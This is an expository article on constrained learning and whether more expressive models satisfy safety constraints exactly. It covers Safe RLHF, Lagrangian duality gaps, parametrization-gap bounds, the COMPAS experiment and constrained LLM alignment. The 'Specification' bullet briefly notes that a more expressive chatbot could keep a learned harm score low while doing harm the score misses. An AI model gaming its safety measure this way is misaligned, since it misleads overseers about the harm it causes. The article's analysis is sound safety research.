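# Does greater model expressiveness make safety constraints easier to satisfy exactly?

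## What it means to satisfy a safety constraint exactly

In machine learning, a safety constraint requires some stated quantity, such as the expected harm of a system's outputs, to stay at or below a limit while training optimizes something else. Constrained learning is the branch of the field that builds such requirements into training. The expressiveness, or capacity, of a class of models is the range of input-output functions it can represent. One result in constrained learning is that, under certain premises, a more expressive class reduces one part of the training error, so the trained model comes closer to meeting its limits. How reassuring this is depends on what "meeting a limit exactly" means, and researchers mean at least four different things by it.

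### A chatbot with a limit on harm

A convenient example comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a method in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then learns to score well on the prediction. Dai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm. From these they trained a reward model r(x, y), which scores how helpful reply y is to prompt x, and a cost model c(x, y), which gives positive scores to harmful replies and negative scores to harmless ones. The training problem is then:

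maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here E is the average over prompts drawn from some distribution and replies drawn from the chatbot, and τ is the limit the developer chooses. A model is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Feasibility alone can be easy to achieve, since a chatbot that refuses every request will meet most limits on harm, but it will help nobody. The hard part is finding the most helpful model among the feasible ones. Papers such as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still use this formulation, sometimes adding a term that keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from.

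Standard training follows the gradient of a single number, so developers replace the constrained problem with an easier one, called a relaxation, that can be expressed as a single number. The simplest relaxation maximizes E[r] − w·E[c], where c is the harm score and the weight w is chosen in advance. The limit τ no longer appears in this objective, so developers control the chatbot's level of harm only indirectly, through w.

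For some problems, no value of w gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a problem in one variable: minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below one half. The correct answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly one half and cos x is about 0.87. The penalized version minimizes cos x + w·sin x, which curves downward, so its lowest point is always at an end of the interval. With w below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. With w above 1, it is x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of the objective. At w = 1, the two ends tie. Similarly, a chatbot developer would be able to get a model that is too harmful or one that is needlessly unhelpful, but nothing in between. In convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with no separate dips), a correct weight exists,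 but problems involving neural networks are rarely convex. Ramirez and colleagues do not extend their criticism to the classical penalty methods that penalize only the part of the harm above the limit.

The Lagrangian relaxation keeps the limit in the formula and lets the weight move:

L = E[r(x, y)] − λ·(E[c(x, y)] − τ), with λ ≥ 0

λ, called the Lagrange multiplier or dual variable, is the penalty per unit of violation. Training alternates between improving the chatbot with λ held fixed and adjusting λ, raising it when expected harm exceeds τ and lowering it when expected harm falls below τ. Dai and colleagues trained their model this way.

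This is a relaxation because the bracket is zero or negative for any feasible chatbot, which makes L at least as large as the chatbot's reward. For any nonnegative multiplier, the highest value of L over all chatbots is therefore at least the highest reward that a feasible chatbot achieves. The developer looks for the multiplier that makes this upper bound as low as possible, and the remaining difference is the duality gap. The cosine problem is a minimization, so its bound is a lower one. The best Lagrangian value is 0.5 and the true value is 0.87, a gap of about 0.37. Convex problems have no gap under mild conditions. Training can still succeed when there is a gap. On the same cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct answer with a moving multiplier after adding a controller to damp its swings.

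### Four senses of "exactly"

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter problem than the one above, requiring a cost at or below zero for every prompt and every reply. They judged that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. Even in this one example, then, satisfying the constraint could mean two different things.

Satisfaction is easiest to establish on the training sample. A developer scores the model's replies to a finite list of prompts and checks that the average is within the limit. This doesn't show how the model behaves on any other prompt.

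The formula with E requires the constraint to hold on average over the distribution. Nobody can compute that average without having every prompt, but it can be bounded. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside part of the data, calculate an upper confidence bound on expected harm, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found". The developer chooses the acceptable chance of releasing an unsafe model. The guarantee covers only harm as measured by the learned cost model, and it assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in training.

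A model can satisfy a constraint on average and still harm some users. Suppose a chatbot's cost, where positive values mean harm, is −2 on 95% of prompts and +10 on the other 5%. Its mean cost is −1.4, which meets a limit of zero, but it is harmful on one prompt in twenty. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) add in *Everywhere Learning* that with several constraints, every average can pass even though no region of inputs satisfies all the requirements together. They instead require the limit to hold at almost every input, meaning with probability one over the data distribution. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) adopts the same formulation, also to stop good regions from compensating for bad ones. Chance constraints fall between the average and this standard, because they tolerate a stated probability of violation. For language models, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language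 Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for safe replies with probability approaching one by steering generation without changing the model's weights.

"Almost every" still refers to a distribution, so it guarantees nothing about inputs outside that distribution. Satisfaction by construction covers those inputs too. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a final layer to a neural network to move any forbidden output to a permitted one. In one example, the network produces two numbers, and the first must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the raw output (3, 5) breaks the rule, and the layer replaces it with (4, 4), the nearest pair that complies. The rule holds even before training and on unanticipated inputs. However, the constraint must be written in a form the layer can solve quickly, which in the main version of HardNet means linear inequalities on the output. Another neural network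 computes a chatbot's harm score from a whole reply, and there is no obvious layer of this kind for that score.

If the score and its limit are fixed, satisfying a constraint at every input implies satisfying it at almost every input, which in turn implies satisfying it on average. The reverse implications do not hold. Satisfying the constraint on the training sample implies none of these three.

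### Expressiveness, size, capability and compute

"Bigger models" can mean several things, but the theorems concern only expressiveness. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) measures expressiveness by a number ν, the parametrization gap. For every function in an ideal class, such as all continuous functions, the model class must contain some function within distance ν. A two-layer network with 10 hidden neurons has a considerably larger ν than one with 1,000. Adding neurons can bring ν arbitrarily close to zero, but its value for a particular network is generally difficult to find, so experimenters use quantities they can count instead.

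The usual proxy for expressiveness is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. It is a reasonable guide only when comparing models with the same architecture. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill, 2025) shows that adding blank tokens to the input and running layers repeatedly widens the range of problems that transformers, the network design behind current language models, can solve without adding parameters.

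Capability, meaning skill at tasks, is different again. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that capability per parameter doubled about every three months on widely used benchmarks, so newer models were much more skilled than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether the same holds for stored facts, using 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. After adjusting for size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with the 1.29 points implied by the earlier law. Parameter count predicts some skills far better than others.

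Training compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, grows roughly with parameters multiplied by data, and developers usually increase both. The three language models in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) have 125, 350 and 760 million parameters and were trained on 2.7, 7.5 and 15.3 billion tokens (word fragments). From the smallest model to the largest, parameters and data each increase about sixfold, so compute increases about 34-fold. If the largest model kept to a safety limit better than the smallest, the reason could be the additional parameters, data or compute.

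Comparisons between models from different companies are even harder to interpret. Developers of closed models often do not disclose parameter counts, as *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) notes, and families of open models differ in many design choices. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) warns that a steep trend between two sizes can partly reflect a weak small model. The Pythia models are an exception because, according to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), they were all trained on identical data with the same procedure and differ only in parameter count. Even among these models, compute rises with size because a larger network does more calculation per token.

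### The nesting argument

Capacity should help if a larger class of models contains every function in a smaller one, as when a wide network can copy a narrow one by setting its extra weights to zero. The larger class then contains the smaller class's most helpful feasible chatbot, with the same reward and the same harm, so its own best feasible chatbot cannot be worse. The larger class may also have a feasible chatbot when the smaller one has none, but the reverse cannot happen. The argument does not require convexity, and it holds for all four senses of "exactly" because each is a condition on the outputs alone.

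*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) compared scoring systems, which add up points for a few features, with decision diagrams, a considerably more complex class. The diagrams allowed a wider range of fairness levels, and demands for accuracy and simplicity narrowed that range less than they did for scoring systems.

The argument doesn't show whether obeying the constraint sacrifices less performance in a larger model class. Enlarging the class also improves the best unconstrained model, and the gap between it and the best constrained model can grow. For example, in a class where every chatbot is harmless and useless, a limit on harm doesn't reduce usefulness. Adding chatbots that are both useful and dangerous makes the limit bind, because it rules out the most useful models.

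More importantly, nesting shows only that a solution exists, and training sometimes cannot find it. A well-studied example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Researchers have shown how to construct transformers that compute PARITY, yet training consistently fails to find such a solution. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, attribute this to the function's sensitivity, since changing any single digit of any string changes the answer. They prove that the parameter settings encoding functions like this occupy a region of zero volume, so a randomly initialized network almost surely starts outside it. Their experiments suggest that the bias against these functions persists through training. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes the wider pattern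 as a gap between expressivity and trainability, and finds it even on relatively simple problems.

How far this carries over to safety is uncertain. Changing one word of a prompt may change the right response, but not every such change does. In that respect a safety rule is perhaps closer to MAJORITY (whether a string has more ones than zeros), which the transformers of Kövér and colleagues learned reliably. PARITY shows that training can miss the right function even when the model class contains it, but experiments are needed to determine whether that happens for a particular safety constraint.

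### Five places where satisfaction can fail

Something can go wrong at five points between the limit a developer has in mind and the behavior of the finished model. Extra capacity can affect each point differently.

- Representation: the model class may contain no function that meets the limit and still does its job well. By the nesting argument, moving to a larger class that contains the old one can only help here.
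- Relaxation: training solves the Lagrangian problem in place of the constrained one, and the answers can differ. In a fairness experiment by Elenter and colleagues, the model violated at least one constraint on 85% of the iterations shown, even after its accuracy had settled; this is the gap that the duality theorems show shrinking as ν falls.
- Surrogate: many requirements are yes-or-no matters with no gradient to follow, so developers train on a smooth stand-in. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, bound the error for stand-ins whose values all lie close to 0 or 1, which a flexible model may find easier to arrange, though nothing obliges it to.
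- Sampling: a model can respect the limit on its training data and exceed it on the distribution behind the data. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that under standard assumptions the chance of meeting the true limit approaches only one half, and extra capacity can make matters worse by offering more ways to fit the sample.
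- Specification: the score may not capture what its designers meant. The cost model of Dai and colleagues rests on crowdworkers' judgments about 14 categories of harm, and a more expressive chatbot may have more ways to keep that score low while doing harm that the score misses.

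## Why a richer model class shrinks the gap left by Lagrangian relaxation

The theorems about capacity concern the relaxation step. A class of two models shows how the Lagrangian and constrained answers can differ, and adding a third shows why a richer class reduces the difference. Like most of this literature, the examples here minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward. "Violation" means the constrained quantity minus its limit, so a negative violation means the constraint is met with room to spare.

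### Two models, then a third

Model A has loss 0 and violation +1. Model B has loss 1 and violation −0.5. Only B is feasible, so the constrained optimum is 1.

The Lagrangian adds λ times the violation to the loss, which gives λ for A and 1 − λ/2 for B. For any λ, training picks the model with the lower value. That lower value is highest at λ = 2/3, where both models come to 2/3, so the dual optimum is 2/3 and the duality gap is 1/3. Training picks A when λ is below 2/3 and B when it is above. At 2/3 the two tie, so training could pick A even though it breaks the limit.

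Suppose a richer class also contains model C, which acts as A on a quarter of inputs and as B on the rest. If losses and violations are spread evenly over the inputs, C has loss 0.75 and violation 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125. C is feasible and has a lower loss than B, so the constrained optimum falls to 0.75. The dual optimum does not change, because C's Lagrangian is a weighted average of A's and B's, so the gap falls from 1/3 to 1/12.

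| Model | Loss | Violation | Lagrangian at λ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| C (A on a quarter of inputs) | 0.75 | −0.125 | 2/3 |
| A on a third of inputs, B on the rest | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A class that can mix A and B in any proportion contains the model in the last row, which meets the limit exactly and has loss 2/3. This loss equals the dual optimum, so the gap is zero. The smaller classes have the same dual optimum, but they have a gap because they don't contain this mixture.

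Enlarging a class doesn't always narrow the gap. A class containing only B has no gap, since its constrained and dual optima are both 1. Adding A opens a gap of 1/3, and adding C narrows it again. The gap depends on how close the class comes to containing the mixtures of its members.

### Splicing functions together

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) generalize this in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*. They call a class of functions decomposable if, for any two functions in the class and any region of the input space, the class also contains the function that equals the first inside the region and the second outside it. The class of all measurable functions is decomposable, but the class of continuous functions is not, because combining two of them this way can create a jump at the region's boundary. Neural networks with a fixed number of parameters also lack this property.

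Splicing gives the right proportions only if the inputs can be divided finely enough. If a single input made up 90% of the data, no region could hold exactly a third of it. The theorem therefore requires an atomless distribution, one in which no single input has positive probability. A theorem of A. A. Lyapunov then supplies a region that carries exactly a third of A's loss, a third of A's violation, and the same shares of B's, so the even spread assumed above is unnecessary. (A chatbot's prompts form a countable set and do have positive probabilities. There the randomness of the replies can do the mixing, since averaging two chatbots' reply probabilities gives another possible chatbot.)

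We can plot each function in such a class as a point whose coordinates are its loss and its violations. By Lyapunov's theorem, these points form a convex set even if the losses are not convex. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) says that an atomless distribution "patches the holes" in the set. Because the set is convex, a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, touches it at the constrained optimum without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the multiplier.

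So the unrestricted problem, over all functions in the ideal class, has no duality gap. This property, called strong duality, also requires that some function meet every limit with room to spare. Chamon and colleagues prove it directly for classification, then extend it to regression through a series of increasingly fine classification problems, which requires a stronger continuity condition. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias, 2023) treats both cases together under fewer assumptions. When the losses are convex in the model's outputs, ordinary convex duality is enough to give the same result.

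### From ideal functions to networks

For real networks, the parametrization gap ν comes in. It measures distance as an average over inputs, so a network class with a small ν may still be far off on rare ones. Chamon and colleagues show that the duality gap for the network class is at most

Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁)

Here M limits how fast any of the losses can change as the model's output changes, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers.

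To prove the bound, suppose we tighten every limit in the ideal problem by Mν and take the best ideal function under the tightened limits. Some network lies within ν of that function, so each of its losses differs by at most Mν. The network therefore meets the original limits, and its objective is at most Mν worse. By strong duality, the tightened optimum equals the original dual function at some set of multipliers λ, plus Mν‖λ‖₁ for the tightening. The dual function over ideal functions can't exceed the one over networks, because the networks are a subset of the ideal functions and a minimum over a subset is never lower. Adding the two errors, Mν and Mν‖λ‖₁, gives the bound.

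The multipliers in the formula thus belong to the tightened problem. In *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020) had already derived a bound of this form for convex losses and interpreted it in terms of how hard the limits are to meet. If the limits hardly affect the solution, the multipliers are near zero and the only error comes from approximating one good function. If the limits are hard to meet, the class has to be very rich before the relaxed problem resembles the original.

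*Learning Samples Importance* explains why wider networks have a smaller ν. A network twice as wide can contain two narrower networks side by side and compute their weighted average, with the output layer weighting the first by p and the second by 1 − p. Each increase in width adds averages that the narrower class lacked, so the class comes closer to containing all the averages of its members.

### Oscillation, and models drawn at random

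When the gap is zero, the relaxation gives the correct optimal value, but it may not identify a model that achieves that value within the limit. In the class containing every mixture of A and B, the gap is zero, but all the mixtures have the same Lagrangian value at λ = 2/3, including those that break the limit.

The usual alternation between model and multiplier is called dual ascent. In its standard form, training fully minimizes the Lagrangian, and then the update adds the model's violation, times a step size η, to the multiplier. For A and B, with a step size of 0.2 and λ starting at 0, training selects A until λ reaches 0.8. B then has the lower Lagrangian, and its slack lowers λ to 0.7 and then to 0.6, where training selects A again. The sequence A, B, B repeats forever. A smaller step narrows the swings in λ, but training still jumps between the same two models.

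Averaged over the cycle, the violation is zero and the loss is 2/3, which is the dual optimum. In general, each step raises λ by at least η times the violation, so after T steps from λ = 0 the average violation is at most λ/(ηT), which goes to zero as T grows if λ stays bounded. Chamon and colleagues use this fact to construct a randomized solution that keeps every model produced in training and draws one at random for each prediction. Their bound on the expected violation does not include the parametrization gap, so even a poor model class can satisfy the constraint in expectation.

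It is a weak sense for safety purposes, because in the example one prediction in three would come from A. Elenter and colleagues also point out that storing a growing collection of models is impractical and that random selection makes decisions harder to explain. They asked when a developer can keep a single model instead.

Developers mostly try to damp the oscillation. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) describes controllers that adjust the multiplier more smoothly than plain dual ascent. These controllers work well in experiments but have little theory behind them, and they can be fragile when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, of the settings tested for one such controller on a reinforcement-learning task, only a narrow range kept the system steady near its limits.

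### Why curvature helps, and where the square root comes from

Elenter and colleagues remove the tie by assuming the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at some minimum rate as the model's output changes. In a variant of the example that meets this assumption, each model outputs a single number p between 0 and 1, with loss p² and violation 1 − 1.5p. Setting p = 0 gives A's loss and violation, and p = 1 gives B's. The best feasible choice is p = 2/3, with loss 4/9.

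The Lagrangian, p² + λ(1 − 1.5p), is now convex in p, with a single minimum at p = 0.75λ. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 8/9, the minimum is at exactly p = 2/3, which is feasible.

If we restrict the class to multiples of 0.1, as a crude stand-in for limited capacity, the optimal multiplier becomes about 0.87, and p = 0.6 ties with p = 0.7. p = 0.7 is feasible, but p = 0.6 exceeds the limit by 0.1. With multiples of 0.01, the tie is between 0.66 and 0.67, and the infeasible one exceeds the limit by only 0.01. Ties still occur in the restricted class, but the tied values are close together, so picking the wrong one does little harm.

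The theorem of Elenter and colleagues extends this to networks. It compares any network that minimizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers with the solution of the ideal problem. On every constraint, the two differ by at most

M[1 + κ₁κ₀(1 + Δ)] · √(2m(Mν/μ₀)(1 + ‖λ‖₁))

Here m is the number of constraints, and μ₀ is the minimum curvature of the objective. κ₀ measures the greatest curvature of the losses relative to μ₀. κ₁ is large when the constraints nearly duplicate one another, and Δ is the larger of the total multipliers in the ideal and network problems. Because the ideal solution is feasible, the formula also bounds how far the network can violate any constraint. If the ideal solution satisfies a constraint with plenty of room to spare, the network may well satisfy it too.

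The proof accounts for two sources of error. The optimal multipliers differ slightly between the network class and the ideal class, and even at the same multipliers the two classes yield slightly different functions. In both cases the proof bounds the *square* of the resulting change in the constraints by a multiple of ν. The square appears because the Lagrangian is nearly flat around its minimum, so a model at distance d from the minimizer has a Lagrangian only about d² higher. A network whose Lagrangian is within about ν of the minimum can therefore be about √ν away from the minimizer. The grid example does better than this worst case because its violation shrinks in proportion to the spacing.

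The square root makes a large difference. If every constant is 1 and there is one constraint, with a multiplier of 4 and ν = 0.01, the duality gap is at most 0.01 × (1 + 4) = 0.05. The violation is at most [1 + 5] × √(2 × 0.01 × 5), or about 1.9.

That second figure is uninformative. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and M is 1, violations can differ by at most 1 across all possible models, so every model already meets a bound of 1.9 above the ideal solution. Lowering the gap bound to 0.01 would require a ν five times smaller, while lowering the violation bound to 0.01 would require one about 36,000 times smaller. The theorem shows that violations must eventually vanish as capacity grows, but at realistic values of ν its bound may be too loose to be informative about a particular network.

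### What the premises require

The theorems require some model to satisfy every constraint with slack, which keeps the multipliers bounded. Chamon and colleagues show that if the loss lies between 0 and B, and some model has slack of at least ξ on every constraint, the multipliers sum to at most B/ξ. For models A and B, this bound is 1/0.5 = 2, compared with a true value of 2/3. As ξ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity. A zero-tolerance rule on a harm score that is never negative leaves no slack, so the theorems don't apply. The cost model of Dai and colleagues avoids this problem because its scores can be negative.

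A richer model class therefore matters most when limits are strict. In the calculation above, raising the multiplier from 4 to 40 raises the gap bound from 0.05 to 0.41 and the violation bound from 1.9 to about 38. To undo the second increase, ν would have to fall about 400-fold. The relevant multiplier is the one at the optimum, which can be far below the values reached during training. In an image-classification experiment by Chamon and colleagues, the multiplier rose above 200 early on and finished between 0 and 0.5.

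Squared error meets the curvature conditions because it is strongly convex in the model's output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets them if predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Error rates do not meet them, because a prediction is either right or wrong. A chatbot's average reward does not meet them either, because it is linear in the chatbot's reply probabilities, unless the developer adds a curved term. The ideal problem still has strong duality in such cases, but the argument that the minimizer is unique no longer applies.

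The theorem requires the constraints' effects on the model to be independent at the ideal solution. Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have less control over this assumption than over the choice of losses. For example, constraints on two heavily overlapping groups of people could make κ₁ very large.

Everything so far assumes that training finds the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all networks. Elenter and colleagues also cover approximate minimization, but their bound then includes the training error ρ as well as ν under the square root. With the same constants as before and a class so rich that ν = 0, a ρ of 0.01 still gives a violation bound of about 0.85. More capacity may make a network easier to train, as there is evidence it does for ordinary losses, but the theorem takes ρ as given.

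Nobody can compute the bound for a given network without knowing ν and M, which Chamon and colleagues list among the quantities that are often hard to estimate. They say that developers usually choose training settings by trial and error. A developer who wants to know the violation has to measure it, which introduces a separate error from finite data.

More recent work has relaxed some of these premises, but with drawbacks. The 2026 bound in *Learning Samples Importance*, for constraints that apply at almost every input, still contains the square root of the capacity gap and requires a strongly convex objective and a strictly feasible model. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) drops convexity altogether. It uses kernel methods, which build functions out of similarities between inputs, and lets the class grow with the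 data. The error in the optimal value then vanishes, but the returned model may still violate the constraints by a fixed amount.

This is because the optimal multipliers determine only an average of the tied models' violations. Suppose one model exceeds the first limit by 1 and is below the second by 1, while another does the reverse. Their average meets both limits, so there is no net change in the multipliers, even though each model breaks one limit. Rahimi and colleagues show that the leftover is zero when the dual function, which gives the lowest Lagrangian value at each multiplier, has no kink at its peak. With A and B, the dual function has a kink at 2/3, where its slope drops from 1 to −0.5. These two slopes are the models' violations. In the curved example, the dual function is smooth. Rahimi and colleagues' guarantee for the returned model also needs an assumption about how solutions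 behave as the data grow.

### Nearly feasible, and how to get the rest of the way

For any ν above zero, the theorem of Elenter and colleagues allows a network to exceed its limits slightly. This is near-feasibility, which the literature has not always distinguished from feasibility. Chamon and colleagues stated in 2020 that the solution of the relaxed problem is always feasible. Their 2021 paper guarantees only that some minimizer is feasible, and A shows why the stronger claim can't hold in general. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) reports the same problem for equality constraints, where the minimizers at the optimal multipliers may be neither unique nor all feasible.

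A developer can get a feasible model instead of a nearly feasible one by training against a stricter limit. If the intended limit on harm is τ and the bound guarantees an excess of at most s, training with a limit of τ − s yields a model within τ. In the grid example with multiples of 0.1, tightening the limit by 0.1 moves the tie from 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.8, which both meet the original limit. However, the model may perform worse, with a loss of 0.64 instead of 0.49.

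The calculation is partly circular because the bound must hold for the *tightened* problem, whose multipliers are generally larger. Some model must also satisfy the tightened limit with room to spare. If the bound is 1.9 and the available slack is 0.5, no margin meets both conditions. Tightening also fails when the class contains only A and B. Tightening the limit by 0.25 changes their violations to 1.25 and −0.25, but they still tie at λ = 2/3, so training can still return A. Tightening works once the class is rich enough for the remaining error to be small compared with the slack. Even then, ν is unknown, so in practice a developer would choose the margin by measuring violations.

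### The COMPAS experiment

Elenter and colleagues tested their predictions on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people with criminal records will reoffend. They trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden nodes for 400 iterations to minimize cross-entropy. The constraints required the network's predictions to stay almost the same when only a person's recorded gender or race changed. They limited the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, to 0.001.

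The limit is so strict that no model can have more than 0.001 of slack, because KL divergence is never negative. A model that always predicts 50% has all of that slack and a cross-entropy of about 0.69, so the B/ξ argument only shows that the multipliers are at most about 690.

Training oscillated much as it does with A and B. After accuracy had settled, each of the constraints but one was violated on 30 to 45% of iterations. These violations did not all occur on the same iterations, so at least one constraint was violated on 85% of iterations, as mentioned earlier. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually have produced an infeasible model.

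These figures count violations but don't measure their size. Elenter and colleagues found that the final model and the randomized solution had similar accuracy and satisfied the constraints to a similar degree, and that both were considerably less sensitive to gender and race than a model trained without constraints. This supports their claim that developers can often keep the final model and skip the randomization.

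They then varied the richness of the class, and the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as richness increased, which agrees with the direction of the theorem. To vary richness, they passed the data through a fixed random linear map into a space with fewer dimensions and treated more dimensions as a richer class, rather than adding neurons or layers. A network that sees only the compressed data can represent fewer functions of the original inputs, so compression does raise ν.

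The random map also mixes gender and race into all the remaining dimensions. With the original inputs, a network can ignore gender by giving it no weight, but with the mapped inputs it can ignore gender and race only by also ignoring some combination of the legitimate features. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the constraint becoming easier to represent, which the nesting argument already predicts, rather than from a smaller relaxation error. Widening the network while holding the inputs fixed would better separate these effects. The COMPAS result is encouraging evidence from one dataset and one small network, but it doesn't show that larger networks satisfy the constraints better for the reason the theorem gives.

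### Closing the gap without a richer class

The augmented Lagrangian can also remove the duality gap, without added capacity. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, alongside the usual multiplier. In the simplest case, with λ = 0 and a weight α on the squared violation, the objective is α for model A and 1 for model B. Any α above 1 makes B the unique minimizer, and the minimum equals the constrained optimum, so the gap closes even though the class still has only two models.

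Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, prove that this works for constrained learning in general, and their result has no term that depends on the richness of the class. Their conditions for zero gap are fairly mild and mostly concern continuity and boundedness. They also need smooth losses, independent constraints and a condition on curvature at the solution, which they admit is hard to check, to guarantee that finite multipliers attain the optimum. Training must still minimize the new objective, and a richer class can still contain better feasible models.

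On COMPAS, with the same kind of constraints, the method's multipliers moved more smoothly than the ordinary Lagrangian's, and its final model was slightly more accurate. Flipping a person's recorded gender changed 1.5% of that model's predictions, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method's final model. Drawing at random from the ordinary method's models did about as well, which suggests that much of the 7.6% was due to where in the cycle training stopped.

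Someone has to choose the weight on the squared penalty, and Rahimi and colleagues object that tuning it along with the multipliers can make training numerically unstable. The controllers described earlier avoid an explicit penalty, and *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* shows that they are equivalent to the augmented method when each multiplier update follows a single gradient step on the model. With several steps between updates, they are no longer equivalent, and the paper recommends using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

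## Constrained alignment of language models

The ideal class for a chatbot contains every possible way of assigning probabilities to replies. The constrained problem has an exact solution over that class, and researchers can estimate parts of that solution before training anything. The theorems for language models bound how far a real network falls short of the exact solution.

### The exact solution

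Recent methods take the problem of Dai and colleagues and add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[h(x, y)] ≥ 0

Here π is the chatbot's distribution over replies, π_ref is that of the reference model (the chatbot before this stage of training), β is the weight on the KL penalty, and h is a learned safety score minus the required level. The safety score is usually the harm score of Dai and colleagues with its sign flipped, and the required level is often the reference model's average score plus an improvement b that the developer chooses. The KL penalty adds the curvature that an average reward lacks, so each multiplier has a single best chatbot.

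To find that chatbot, fix λ and write s = r + λh for the combined score. Then define a new distribution that reweights the reference model's replies:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for s and substituting the result into the Lagrangian gives, for each prompt,

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on the chatbot, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the unique best chatbot for that λ, and the dual function is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. This function is convex in λ, and its slope is the expected value of h under π_λ. If the best multiplier is positive, the slope there is zero, so the corresponding chatbot meets the limit exactly.

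Suppose there is one prompt with two possible replies. Reply A has reward 1 and safety −1, and reply B has reward 0 and safety +1. The reference model gives each reply probability one half, β is 1, and average safety must be at least 0. The formula gives A a weight of exp(1 − λ) and B a weight of exp(λ). With no constraint (λ = 0), A has probability of about 73% and average safety is −0.46. Average safety reaches zero when the weights are equal, which requires 1 − λ = λ, so λ = 0.5 and each reply has probability one half. The objective and the dual function both equal 0.5, so there is no duality gap.

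Small errors in λ now have a limited effect. At λ = 0.4, A's probability is 55% and average safety is −0.10. The effect grows as β shrinks. With β = 0.1, the best multiplier is still 0.5, but at λ = 0.4 A's probability is 88% and average safety is −0.76. As β approaches zero, the problem approaches the tie between two models described in the previous section.

### One-shot and iterative dualization

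The dual function depends only on averages over the reference model's replies, so a developer can estimate the best multiplier before training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and minimized the estimated dual function. They then fixed λ and trained the chatbot once on the combined score. For Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted safety gains were close to those measured after training.

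The one-shot method finds the right multiplier λ for the ideal distribution. If the trained network differs from that distribution, its average safety will differ too, and the method does not correct λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, start from the one-shot λ and return to the usual alternation between updating the network and updating λ. They base each update of λ on the measured safety of the trained network's own replies. In their main experiment they ran four rounds, each with one pass through the training data, and measured safety on 64 replies to each of 600 prompts. This took about six hours, roughly two and a half hours more than the one-shot method.

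### The bound for language models

Zhang and colleagues assume that for every distribution over replies, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it on every prompt. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in reply probabilities, and they require the KL penalties to match to within ν as well. They then show that the duality gap is at most

(M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν

M is the largest absolute value of any reward or of h. This bound is the general bound from the previous section with an extra βν to account for errors in the KL penalty. The multipliers are again those of a slightly tightened problem.

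The best multipliers for the network can also differ from those for the ideal class. Zhang and colleagues bound the distance between them by

√((2/μ)(M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν)

where μ is the curvature of the dual function at its minimum and λ now stands for the network's own multipliers. As in the theorem of Elenter and colleagues, the square root comes from flatness, here that of the dual function near its minimum. The bound on the safety shortfall is also proportional to √ν.

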